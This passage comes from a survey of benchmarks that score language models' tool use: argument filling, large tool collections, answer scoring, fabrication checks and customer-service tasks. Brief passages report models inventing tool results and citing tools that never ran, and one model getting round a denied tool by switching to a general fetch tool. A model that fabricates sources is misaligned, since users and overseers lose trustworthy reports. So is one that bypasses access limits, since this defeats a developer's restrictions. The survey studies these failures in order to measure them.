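| `metal_price(symbols="XAU", base="USD")` | Yes | Pass | Pass |
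| `metal_price(base="USD", symbols="XAU")` | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| `metal_price(symbols="XAG", base="USD")` | No, this is silver | Fail | Fail |
| `metal_price(symbols="XAU", base="CNY")` | Yes, in yuan | Fail | Fail |

The syntax tree solves the problem in the second row, because the order of named arguments doesn't affect the comparison, but it doesn't solve the one in the last row. If the tool can give prices in yuan, this call returns about 13,899 yuan per ounce, and five ounces come to the same 69,495 yuan as before. The call also saves a step, since the user wanted yuan. It fails only because whoever wrote the reference didn't think to include "CNY" in the accepted values. An audit has also found errors in BFCL, so a failed comparison doesn't always mean the model made a mistake.

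### What BFCL's overall score now measures

Single calls have become a small part of BFCL. Its third version added conversations with several turns, in which the model's calls change a simulated system such as a social network. After each turn, the software compares the system's state with the reference state. Any calls that lead to the right state can pass, so this method avoids the problem with "CNY" in tasks that change something. It is also stricter than checking only the final state, because a model that makes a mistake in one turn fails even if it repairs the mistake in the next. Some of these tasks leave out a function or an argument that the model needs, and others add a lot of extra text.

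Version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of an evaluation toolkit. The memory tests cover three ways of storing information, and one of the search tests withholds the short previews that search engines usually show. EvalScope gives these weights for the overall score:

| Part | Weight | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
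| Agentic | 40% | Web search and memory |
| Multi-turn | 30% | Conversations with state checks |
| Live | 10% | Calls to functions that users contributed |
| Non-live | 10% | Calls to functions that experts selected |
| Hallucination | 10% | Requests that no listed function can satisfy |

A model that scored 90% on each of the last three parts, 60% on multi-turn tasks and 50% on agentic ones would get 0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 65% overall. A ten-point fall in its accuracy on live calls would lower the total by only one point, while the same fall in the agentic part would lower it by four. Because the overall score depends mainly on long tasks that mix many abilities, the separate parts are more useful to anyone interested in tool selection or arguments. Format sensitivity doesn't count toward the overall score.

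It is hard to tell where the leading models stand on version 4. LLM Stats' *BFCL-V4*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, lists eight models. Three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 from early 2026 lead with 72.9%, 72.2% and 68.5%. The first has 397 billion parameters and the third 27 billion, so size made surprisingly little difference. But eight models are too few to show the state of the field in late 2026. Results from different sources may not be comparable either. For example, Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, part of a UK government library of evaluations, uses a simplified selection of the tasks.

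Patil and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the best models did very well on single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results. More recent work on filling in arguments suggests that even single calls can be difficult.

### Filling in difficult arguments

"XAU" and "USD" are easy arguments to fill in because each is a short code and neither depends on the other. Calls to business software can be much more complicated. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) examines such calls with ParamBench, a set of 1,022 calls to 81 functions for managing cloud networks. The model is given an instruction, the schemas and the results of earlier calls, and has to fill every argument of the next call with a correct value. Each case names the tool, so the model can't fail by choosing the wrong one. RoTBench instead makes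 the model choose a tool and scores its arguments only if the choice is right (*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, 2025).

Yu and colleagues identify three sources of difficulty. Arguments can be nested, with a list inside an object inside another list. One argument can determine whether another is required, such as an identifier that the call needs only for one type of connection. And a value may have to come from the result of an earlier call, where the model has to find the right field among dozens. A fixed rule uses these features to assign each call to one of five levels:

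| Level | Nesting | Arguments that depend on one another | Values from earlier results | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No | None | 102 |
| 2 | Up to one layer | No | At most one, easy to reach | 198 |
| 3 | Up to two layers | No | Any number | 208 |
| 4 | Up to three layers | Yes | Any number | 256 |
| 5 | All other calls | | | 258 |

The levels are a useful rough guide, but they don't always rise with difficulty. A call with three layers of nesting and no dependent arguments falls into level 5, and adding a dependent argument would move it down to level 4. Yu and colleagues also give an example of a level 5 call whose arguments are four plain pieces of text, although under the rule a call without nesting can't get past level 4.

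The example does show why arguments can be hard. A user reports slow queries in a database and wants performance curves from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time "today". The model has to take the database's identifier from an earlier result, turn the user's description into three technical names, and convert the times to UTC, which puts the start at 19:00 on the previous day. Another earlier result shows that the slow queries began at 19:02, and a model that used 19:02 as the start time would fail.

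ParamBench reports exact match, the share of calls in which every argument equals the reference, and F1, which gives partial credit for each correct field. The table shows the results of four large models that received three worked examples. The last column gives their exact match on BFCL calls that Yu and colleagues adapted so that the model only had to fill in the arguments.

| Model | ParamBench, exact match | ParamBench, F1 | BFCL arguments, exact match |
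|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 80.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 39.2% | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.9% | 78.9% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.5% | 78.5% | 63.8% |

The gap between the two ParamBench scores is about what we would expect if errors were spread over many calls. A model that gets each field right 80% of the time would get all four fields of a call right about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Wrong values caused nearly all the failures. In a check of seven leading models, only 2.1% of failed calls broke the schema, so a benchmark that tests only whether a call is well formed would have passed the rest.

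This finding also raises a doubt about the reference calls. Yu and colleagues took some of them from human-verified records of real work. They generated the difficult ones from the schemas, and kept a generated call if it had the required fields, obeyed the schema and matched its assigned level. Those checks can't detect a well-formed call with a wrong value, which is the kind of error the models make. Some of the failures at the higher levels may therefore be due to faulty reference calls. The paper doesn't report how well a human expert would do.

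The BFCL scores should also be read with caution. Without examples, GPT-5.4 scored 5.7% because the software couldn't read its calls, and three examples raised this to 61.6%. Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, on a few hundred BFCL cases, and it reached 76.4%. It probably learned the dataset's conventions, such as whether to include an optional argument, which larger models had to guess from three examples. Such a small model is unlikely to understand arguments better than Claude Opus 4.7 in general.

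The training method resembles the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. A probe reads the model's internal activity just before the model writes a value and predicts whether the value will be correct. Yu and colleagues used it to select the model's own best answers for further training. Averaged over five open models and seven benchmarks, ordinary training on a small set of correct answers raised exact match from 19.7% to 51.6%, and the full method raised it to 59.6%. After ordinary training, Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the level 1 calls but none at level 5. Using the probe both in training and to help choose among several attempts at each call raised level 5 to about 12%.

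### Offering hundreds of tools

In ParamBench, the model is given the right tool, and in MetaTool's scenario test it chooses from at most 15. Most models in the MetaTool test chose less accurately as the list grew from 5 tools to 15. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger collection of 552 working tools from 65 MCP servers, including ones for maps, flights, files and databases, with 250 tasks written for them. A model can receive only the servers that a task needs, a standard set of about 220 tools, or the whole collection. The standard set contains every tool that the tasks require, so the other 330 or so are only distractions.

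| Model | Needed servers only | About 220 tools | All 552 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 23.4% (in prompt) | Not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.6% | 52.1% | Not tested |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0% | 59.1% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.8% | 32.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |

Most of the 12 models did worse with the standard set than with only the needed servers, but three did as well or better. Lei and colleagues conclude that models built for this kind of work can benefit from a larger choice of tools. Qwen3-235B-2507's gain of 8.4 points supports this, but Claude 4 Sonnet, their main example, gained only 0.1 points, less than a single task, and lost 18 points with the full collection. More tools seem to help some models up to a point, but both models in the table that could use the full collection did worse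 with it.

Adding tools also left less room for the results of the model's calls. The schemas of all 552 tools take up about 147,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes, and Claude 4 Sonnet can process 200,000. That leaves little room for results, so some of the lost accuracy may come from a lack of space.

GPT-5's 45-point drop is even harder to interpret, because it can't be attributed to the number of tools alone. OpenAI's software accepted at most 128 tools, so Lei and colleagues had to describe the 220 tools in the prompt. When they did the same with Claude 4 Sonnet, its score fell from 62.4% to 15.1%, and the model often made up the tools' replies.

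A retriever, the usual remedy for large tool collections, didn't restore the lost accuracy here. Lei and colleagues had each model describe the servers it needed and gave it the five closest matches. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 39.8% with the retriever and 52.1% when it could see all 220 tools. GPT-5 scored 45.0% with the retriever, which was better than when it saw all the tools but still far worse than with the right servers. If the retriever leaves out a server that the task needs, the model may be unable to complete the task.

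### Why benchmarks score calls, and what they miss

Researchers score tool selection more often than any other part of tool use, at least if the term includes the arguments, mostly because calls are easy to check. A call is short and has a fixed structure, so a program can check it in a fraction of a second and get the same result every time. Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it as an advantage of *MTU-Bench* that all its scores come from comparing calls with references, without a human or GPT as judge. Plans and final answers are harder to compare with a reference, because a plan can take many valid forms and an answer can use any wording.

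Researchers disagree about whether tool selection or arguments have been neglected, because a comparison of whole calls covers both together. In 2023, Huang and colleagues counted only one of six earlier benchmarks as testing which tool a model selects, and thought that most of the work had gone into arguments and results. In 2026, Yu and colleagues wrote that researchers had concentrated on selecting tools and ordering calls and had largely neglected arguments. A single pass-or-fail result for the call, such as BFCL's, can't be split into separate scores for selection and arguments.

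The main objection to all such comparisons is that different tools can meet the same need. A web search could find the gold price as well as the metals tool does, but a benchmark that lists only the metals tool as correct would count the search as an error. Some benchmarks remove the overlap in advance. Huang and colleagues started with 390 tools from OpenAI's list of plugins and merged those with similar functions, so that each single-tool request had one correct label. TRAJECT-Bench, by He and colleagues, does the same. But real collections contain many overlapping tools, so a score from a tidied list may not carry over to them.

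Benchmarks can instead accept more than one solution, as BFCL does for individual argument values and PlanBench-XL does for whole solution paths. This works as long as the designers can foresee the alternatives. ToolEyes has GPT-4 judge whether the chosen tool suits the tested model's stated reasoning.

MCPVerse scores only the outcome, not the choice of tool. An LLM judge compares written answers with the reference, and scripts check changes to files. For questions whose answers change, such as flight times, other scripts look up the current answer. In one task, Claude 4 Sonnet tried the expected tool but supplied text for an argument that had to be true or false, and the tool denied access. The model stopped without completing the task when only the needed servers were available, but with the standard set it switched to a general tool for fetching data and succeeded. Lei and colleagues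 count this as a success, though they also call it "hacking", and a developer who had restricted access on purpose might well object. The outcome score also doesn't record the wrong argument that blocked the first attempt.

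## Turning tool results into an answer

MCPVerse judges the model's final output, which for many requests is a written reply. In the gold-and-shares request, the model still has to turn two prices and an exchange rate into an answer the user can rely on. A reply is correct if its statements are true, and supported (or "faithful") if they follow from the tool results and the user's own figures. It is complete if it covers everything the user asked, and relevant if it leaves out what the user didn't ask.

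A reply can have some of these properties without the others. A model that guessed the total from memory might be correct without support. If the metals tool returned last year's price, a model that used it would give a supported answer that is wrong. A reply that values only the gold is incomplete, and one that hides the right total in a history of the gold standard is partly irrelevant. The common scoring methods cover the four properties unevenly:

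| Method | Correct | Supported | Complete | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the reply with a stored answer | Yes | No | If the stored answer has every part | No |
| Ask a judge whether the reply solves the request | Partly | Only if the judge sees the tool results | Yes | Partly |
| Look for a list of factual claims in the reply | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Return a value that contradicts the model's memory | No | Yes | No | No |
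| Work out what the tools should return and check every value | Yes | Yes | For the required values | No |

### One total under three scoring rules

Exact-match scoring marks GPT-4's total of 941,269,495.87 yuan wrong because the tool results give 941,269,495.33. Rounding to whole yuan still leaves a mismatch, since the totals become 941,269,496 and 941,269,495. A tolerance of one yuan accepts GPT-4's total.

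A judge's verdict depends on its instructions. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tells its judge to accept numbers within 5% of the reference and not to require exact cents in large sums. The table applies the three rules to GPT-4's total and to three other replies, assuming the judge follows the 5% rule.

| Reply | Exact match | Within one yuan | Judge with a 5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
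| 941,269,495.87 yuan (GPT-4) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "Roughly 941 million yuan" | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 941,200,000 yuan (forgets the gold) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 130,009,599 yuan (dollars reported as yuan) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The margin has to be smaller than the mistakes the judge is supposed to catch. In the third row, five per cent of the total is about 47 million yuan, nearly 700 times the value of the gold, so the judge could accept a reply that left out half of the request.

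Qu and colleagues also list BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 among the usual measures for answers. These measures compare wording, so a factually wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the reference is "The combined value is 941,269,495 yuan" and each number counts as one word. A reply with the same sentence but the wrong number, 130,009,599, shares five of the six words, in order, and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.83. The reply "Roughly 941 million yuan" is correct, but it shares only the last word and gets 0.20.

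### From known answers to judged ones

ToolQA (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) was an early benchmark that scored only the answer. It has 13 tools and 1,530 questions with known answers. According to Qu and colleagues, models can answer these questions only by using the tools. A correct answer is therefore indirect evidence that the tool results support it. The method needs short answers that don't change over time.

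ToolBench (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) has more open requests and 16,464 tools, most of which ran on live services. Its designers had no fixed answers to compare with, so they used ChatGPT as a judge. The pass rate is the share of requests that the judge considers completed within a limited number of calls. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's attempt to another model's. A winning attempt can still be wrong. Qu and colleagues warn that this evaluator doesn't necessarily reflect what users prefer, and that the tools in such benchmarks are often inaccessible or broken. A model's pass rate can fall just because a live tool has stopped working.

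StableToolBench (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tried to fix this. A virtual server replays stored tool results, and a language model makes up a result when none is stored. Only solvable requests count toward the scores, and GPT-4 replaces ChatGPT as the judge. These changes made scores more repeatable, but a simulated share price isn't the real one, so an answer can now be fully supported by the tool results and still be false. ToolEyes, which came out between the two, also used GPT-4 to judge the quality of answers.

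### Splitting an answer into claims

MCP-Atlas, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, scores each task with many small judgments instead of a single verdict. It has 1,000 tasks that run on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. In each task, the model has access to 6 to 37 tools and needs 2 to 8 of them, but the request never names the ones it needs. Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours writing and checking each task.

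They also broke the correct answer to each task into separate factual claims, 4.7 on average. The scoring then works as follows:

1. The judge reads one claim and the model's final answer, and decides whether the answer fulfils the claim (1), partly fulfils it (0.5) or doesn't (0).
2. The software repeats this for every claim and averages the results. Bandi and colleagues call the average coverage.
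3. The model passes the task if its coverage is at least 0.75.

Checking an answer against a list of claims seems to be a good way to detect whether it is incomplete. In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising, and the start date and locality of the company's own campaign with the highest engagement rate. Two of the five claims concern the paper, and the other three state that three campaigns tie for first place and give their dates and localities. GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaign data, so it scored 2 out of 5, or 0.4, and failed. GPT-5 presented one campaign as the answer, mentioned the other two in a note and received full marks. Without that note, it might have scored 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 out of 5, or 0.6, and failed.

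With four or five claims, though, a model can miss one entirely and still pass. When Bandi and colleagues raised the pass mark to 0.90, the pass rate of Muse Spark, a model from Meta, fell from 82.2% to 71.2%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 75.3% to 56.4%.

The result also depends on how the experts divide the answer into claims. Suppose the gold request had three claims: the value of the gold, the value of the shares and the total. A reply that gave 941,200,000 yuan for both the shares and the total would miss the first claim, score 0.67 and fail. If the experts added a fourth claim for the exchange rate and the reply included it, the same reply would score 0.75 and pass.

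Checking claims doesn't test whether the tool results support the answer, because the judge is given only the claim and the final answer. A model that guessed correctly would pass, although the tasks are meant to make guessing difficult. The judge also checks only whether the expected claims are present, so false or irrelevant additions usually don't lower the score. This is partly deliberate, because Bandi and colleagues wanted scores that didn't depend on how wordy a model was.

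The choice of judge makes a modest difference. Averaged over 20 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge passed 65.4% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.9% and GPT-5.4 passed 62.3%. Most models kept their rank or moved by one place, but Claude Opus 4.7 came second with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, fifth with Claude Opus 4.6 and third with GPT-5.4.

### Where the failures on MCP-Atlas come from

For every failed task, an LLM compared the model's trajectory with a reference and chose one of 11 types as the main cause. Bandi and colleagues report that 63.3% of about 6,900 failures were "cognitive" and only 36.7% involved tool calls. They conclude that what happens after the model has access to the tools is often the main problem. But "cognitive" includes misunderstanding the request and stopping too soon, which are failures of intent comprehension and planning. Grouping the 11 types by stage gives a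 different picture:

| Stage | Types of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Misunderstood the task, ignored a condition | 16.8% |
| Carrying the plan through | Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| Choosing and calling tools | No tool used, wrong tool, malformed call, no recovery from an error | 36.7% |
| Turning results into an answer | Combined results wrongly, misread a result, made a logical error, invented a fact | 27.8% |

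Answer organisation therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the failures, less than choosing and calling tools. The groups don't perfectly separate the stages, because a logical error can occur before the final answer, but 63.3% is clearly not the share of failures that occur when a model writes its answer.

Errors in combining tool results may account for a growing share of failures. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped early in 36.3% of its failures, or about 8% of all tasks, and combined results wrongly in about 2% of tasks. Opus 4.7 stopped early in less than 1% of tasks but combined results wrongly in about 5%. Bandi and colleagues suggest that the newest models keep working to the end of a task and then make mistakes with the evidence they collected.

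However, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model GLM-5.1, from three different companies, failed in almost the same ways. Each stopped early in less than 4% of its failures, compared with at least 11% for every other model. They also had the lowest rates of wrong tools and the highest rates of malformed calls and logical errors. Greater ability doesn't easily explain this, because Muse Spark scored higher than all three without sharing the pattern. A similar pattern could appear if the LLM that diagnosed failures had been a different version, or had been given different instructions, for these three models.

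Part of the apparent shift since 2025 from tool errors to cognitive ones comes from moving failures where the model stops too early from the first group to the second. At the launch of MCP-Atlas, Scale AI's *Actions, Not Words* (2025) named tool usage as the main cause of failure, but it included stopping too early in that category.

Scores have risen quickly. GPT-5 led at the launch in September 2025 with 44.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 later took first place with 62.3%, as Scale AI reported when it publicly released half of the tasks. In April 2026, the company upgraded the judge, added retries after temporary tool errors and replaced the limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Opus 4.5 then scored 69.8%, so the new procedure added 7.5 points. By late October 2026, Scale AI listed Muse Spark 1.1 first with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. Each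 score has a margin of error of about two points, so their order is uncertain.

### When a tool contradicts the model's memory

It is hard to tell whether a model used a tool result when it might already have known the answer. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) solves this by having the tools return invented values that differ from what a model is likely to remember. For example, if a model remembered gold at about 1,900 dollars an ounce and the tool returned 2,600, the price in the reply would show which value the model had used.

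The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 200 each from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each field, 150 tasks need a tool. The other 50 are control tasks, where the model has the same tools but should answer directly. The model first either calls a tool or answers directly. If it calls a tool, the software returns the invented result, and the model has to write its answer without further calls.

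Every response gets one label. For tasks that need a tool, the three failures are "Tool-Skip" (the model makes no valid call), "Result-Ignore" (it calls the tool but doesn't use the result) and "Output-Fabrication" (it adds structured details, such as a date or status, that the tool didn't return). On control tasks, any call counts as "Unnecessary-Tool-Use". A set of rules and two LLM judges each choose a label, and the majority decides. The judges are included mainly because the rules can reject a faithful paraphrase. On average, the rules alone counted 71.05% of the responses to tasks that need a tool as correct, while the majority vote counted 75.02%.

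The next table shows six of the 19 models. The first four columns add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The fifth is calculated from them and shows how often the response was correct when the model called a tool.

| Model | Correct tool use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Correct after a call | Correct on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 97.9% | 97.18% |
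| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33% | 19.87% | 0.67% | 0.13% | 99.0% | 98.79% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% | 92.2% | 97.20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 2.02% | 0.40% | 97.0% | 98.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 82.6% | 8.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 59.6% | 0.00% |

Soni concludes from the best score, 86.33%, that models can still improve at using tools faithfully. That is true of the whole process, but most of the missing 13.67 points come from skipped calls. Once Grok-4.3 had called a tool, it used the result correctly about 98% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B did even better after a call but ranks lower because it skipped more of them. For most of these models, the overall score reflects the decision to use a tool more than the answer. The separate labels are more useful. They show that GPT-5.4 Mini ignored results eight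 times as often as Qwen3.6-27B, although the two have almost the same overall score.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are similar in size, but their accuracy on control tasks differs by 89 points. Llama called a tool in 77.73% of these tasks, and each call counted as a failure regardless of the answer, so its 8.91% accuracy doesn't measure the share of questions it could answer. Llama also got more than half of the remaining control tasks wrong, so unnecessary calls don't explain the whole gap. The smaller Llama model also tended to call tools unnecessarily and the smaller Qwen model did not, so the cause is probably how the two families were trained.

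The rate at which models ignored tool results also varied by field. Among the 17 models outside the Llama family, the median was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity when measured by the rules alone. Models may be more strongly biased toward particular values for share prices than for security flaws. Soni does not claim that the competing values come from memory, because the test shows only that the answer differs from the tool result.

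Departing from a tool's result isn't always a mistake. If a tool returned three dollars for an ounce of gold, a sensible model would question the figure or at least warn the user. A benchmark that rewards trust in every tool result could favour models that never notice a broken tool. The tasks are also simpler than most real requests. They have a single turn and one chance to call tools, they cover five fields, and all the tool results are invented. They test whether a model passes on what a tool returned, but hardly test whether it can combine three results into a total.

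Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, never made a valid tool call on the tasks that needed one. In several cases they still gave plausible values and named a tool as the source, so users could not have known that no tool had run.

### Checking every reported value

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examines this kind of fabrication with simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Nearly all of these tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so a program can work out what the correct calls would have returned. This program, the validator, checks four things:

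- The model made the necessary calls.
- Their arguments were right.
- Any records ended in the required state.
- The answer contains every required value, and every value of a recognised type, such as a temperature or a price, comes from the correct tool results or the request.

The benchmark originally used stored references such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task but don't contain the answer. A text rule passed any reply that shared the beginning of the reference or one of its first longer words. Three LLM judges also compared replies with the same references. The table shows the share of replies each method accepted as correct for five of the seven models compared.

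| Model | Text rule | Majority of three LLM judges | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 48.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6% | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of these attempts. It typically wrote a tool call together with a final answer based on a made-up result, and the software accepted the answer without running the call. The text rule passed many of these replies because they repeated the city or event named in the user's request.

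Human annotators made the same mistake. Three of them labelled 100 attempts using only the task descriptions, and they agreed closely. The validator disagreed with their majority in 18 cases. Gurram checked these against the correct tool results and found that the validator was right in 16 and the annotators in none, while two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the model had run no tool but had described a plausible result. Close agreement between annotators, or between a judge and annotators, is therefore weak evidence that an answer is supported if none of them saw what the tools returned.

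A second experiment shows how much such judges can miss. Gurram replaced one argument of the first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London, so that the model received accurate data about the wrong thing. The error rate measured by the validator rose by 22 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%, while the rate measured by the three LLM judges on the same attempts rose by only 2.5 points. The judges had already marked most answers wrong before the change, and they couldn't tell from the task description which temperature was right.

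The fabrication rates depend partly on the software. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of attempts with this software and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. The models are also fairly old. The validator is more widely useful than these rates, but it needs rules for each type of request, and Gurram wrote them for 38 templates. These rules allow an answer to contain simple derived values, such as an average or a converted unit. Calculating the total in the gold request requires multiplying and adding three tool results and two quantities from the user, so the validator would flag even a perfect answer as unsupported unless someone first gave it the formula.

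## Scoring the completed task

Most of the prominent benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 give the model a realistic task, let it work to the end and check whether the task succeeded. Unlike Gurram's validator, they don't trace every value in an answer.

### A customer-service task in τ²-Bench

Barres and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ²-Bench in June 2025 as the successor to τ-bench. The tested model acts as a customer-service agent for an online shop, an airline or a phone company. A second model, GPT-4.1 in the original experiments, plays the customer.

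| Domain | Tasks | Agent's tools | Customer's tools | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 115 | 13 | None | Final database and required information |
| Airline | 50 | 12 | None | Final database and required information |
| Telecom | 114 | 13 | 30 | Conditions that must hold at the end |

One airline task shows how the parts fit together:

1. The agent receives the airline's policy. Among other rules, it can't change a basic economy ticket, and it can't cancel one more than 24 hours after booking.
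2. The customer has private instructions. They want to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, and if a change is impossible, they want to cancel and rebook.
3. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, booked 21 hours ago. A change is therefore out of the question, but there is still time to cancel.
4. The agent cancels the ticket, books the new flight and tells the customer.
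5. The software compares the final database with the reference. If the task also requires the agent to tell the customer something, such as a price, the software looks for it in the agent's messages.

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that an attempt in the airline and retail domains passes only if the database ends in the correct state and the agent gave the customer the right information. The second condition is needed because the database check doesn't cover what the agent told the customer. The database check covers the whole database, so it also catches changes that nobody asked for. The telecom check is looser because it tests only listed conditions, such as whether the phone has service. An agent that also made a needless change could still pass.

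τ²-Bench adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to talk them through the repair. Barres and colleagues combined small faults into 2,285 possible tasks and picked 114. GPT-4.1 passed 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telecom tasks.

To measure how much of the difficulty came from the conversation, they removed the customer and gave the agent all the tools and a written summary of the problem. GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Guiding another person was clearly hard for these models, but GPT-4.1 still failed almost half of the tasks on its own, so the conversation wasn't its only problem.

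Errors by the simulated customer also limit the scores. Annotators who read samples of the conversations found customer errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% of those about airlines, 12% of those about retail and 6% of those about telecom. With that simulator, even a perfect agent might have passed only about 88% of the retail tasks.

Later models did much better. In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reported that text agents that reason before replying scored about 85%. In its new banking domain, however, where the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. When Sierra gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the rate rose to only 40%, so finding the documents was just part of the difficulty.

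### What repeated trials add

Barres and colleagues ran every task four times and reported pass^k, the chance that a model passes the same task in all k attempts. If a model passes a task in three of its four runs, its pass^1 is 3/4. Its pass^2 is 1/2, because three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes. Its pass^3 is 1/4 and its pass^4 is 0.

Consistency matters for customer service because the same kind of request arrives thousands of times. In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^8 of less than 25% on the retail tasks of the original *τ-bench*. An ordinary average doesn't show this inconsistency, because a model that always passes the same half of the tasks gets the same average as one that passes every task half the time. The second model might improve a lot with another attempt or a check before each action, while the first would still lack something it needs for the other half.

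Some of the variation between runs comes from the simulated customer, which may word things differently each time or make a serious error in only some runs. Repeated trials therefore measure the reliability of the agent and the simulator together.

### Toolathlon and the lost details

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to office and technical work. Its benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 tasks in 32 applications with 604 tools, and models need about 20 turns for a typical task. In one task, the model must collect students' Python homework from an inbox, run each program, and enter a grade in the course software: 10 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest version counts.

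Each task has its own script that checks the final state. If the right answer changes over time, as with a company's current shareholders, the script looks it up. Li and colleagues argue that these fixed rules are more reliable and repeatable than an LLM judge, but they also take a lot of work. A graduate student needed four to six hours to implement a task, and each round of checking took about five more hours.

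Li and colleagues ran each model three times. The table shows the models' average success rates and how often they succeeded in at least one run and in all three.

| Model | Average | At least one run | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 30.6% | 43.5% | 16.7% |
| Grok-4 | 27.5% | 38.9% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 20.1% | 27.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 21.3% | 2.8% |

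These scores date from October 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since, so they don't show the current limit. The pattern within each row is more useful because it shows how consistently a model solves tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 22 tasks every time, 34 tasks (nearly a third of the benchmark) only once or twice, and 52 tasks never.

As with the gold request, a zero doesn't show which ability failed. Suppose the homework task involves a class of 30, and three models make different mistakes:

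| What the model does | Type of failure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grades each student's first submission instead of the latest | Intent comprehension | 0 |
| Leaves out the step of running the programs and guesses from the code, sometimes wrongly | Planning | 0 |
| Does everything right, but enters 0 instead of 10 for one student | Argument filling | 0 |

The third model got 29 of 30 grades right but scores the same as a model that never opened the inbox. A strict rule makes sense here because one wrong grade harms the student who receives it.

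Li and colleagues had to examine the trajectories to explain the failures. They found no significant correlation between models' success rates and how often their tool calls returned errors, perhaps because an error message can help a model correct its next call. They also suspected that models often stopped before looking at everything relevant.

### Nine smaller scores in MCP-Bench

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) kept the long, realistic tasks but reported more than one score. The benchmark has 104 tasks and connects models to 28 working MCP servers with 250 tools. Each task comes with ten servers it doesn't need, which add more than 100 irrelevant tools. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote each task precisely, then rewrote it as a vaguer request that names no tools or steps. People inspected the tasks.

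Three of the scores come from fixed rules: the share of calls that name a real tool, the share that fit the tool's schema and the share that run without an error. The judge model, o4-mini, assigns the other six after reading both versions of the request, an analysis of how the tools depend on one another, a summary of the trajectory and the final answer. It scores each attempt five times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the software averages the results.

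| Score | Source | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool names | Rules | 96.1% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Calls that fit the schema | Rules | 89.4% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Calls that ran | Rules | 90.9% | 92.8% | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| Task fulfilment | Judge | 0.261 | 0.394 | 0.641 | 0.677 |
| Support from tool results | Judge | 0.295 | 0.542 | 0.706 | 0.828 |
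| Suitable tools | Judge | 0.352 | 0.627 | 0.724 | 0.767 |
| Accurate arguments | Judge | 0.310 | 0.587 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
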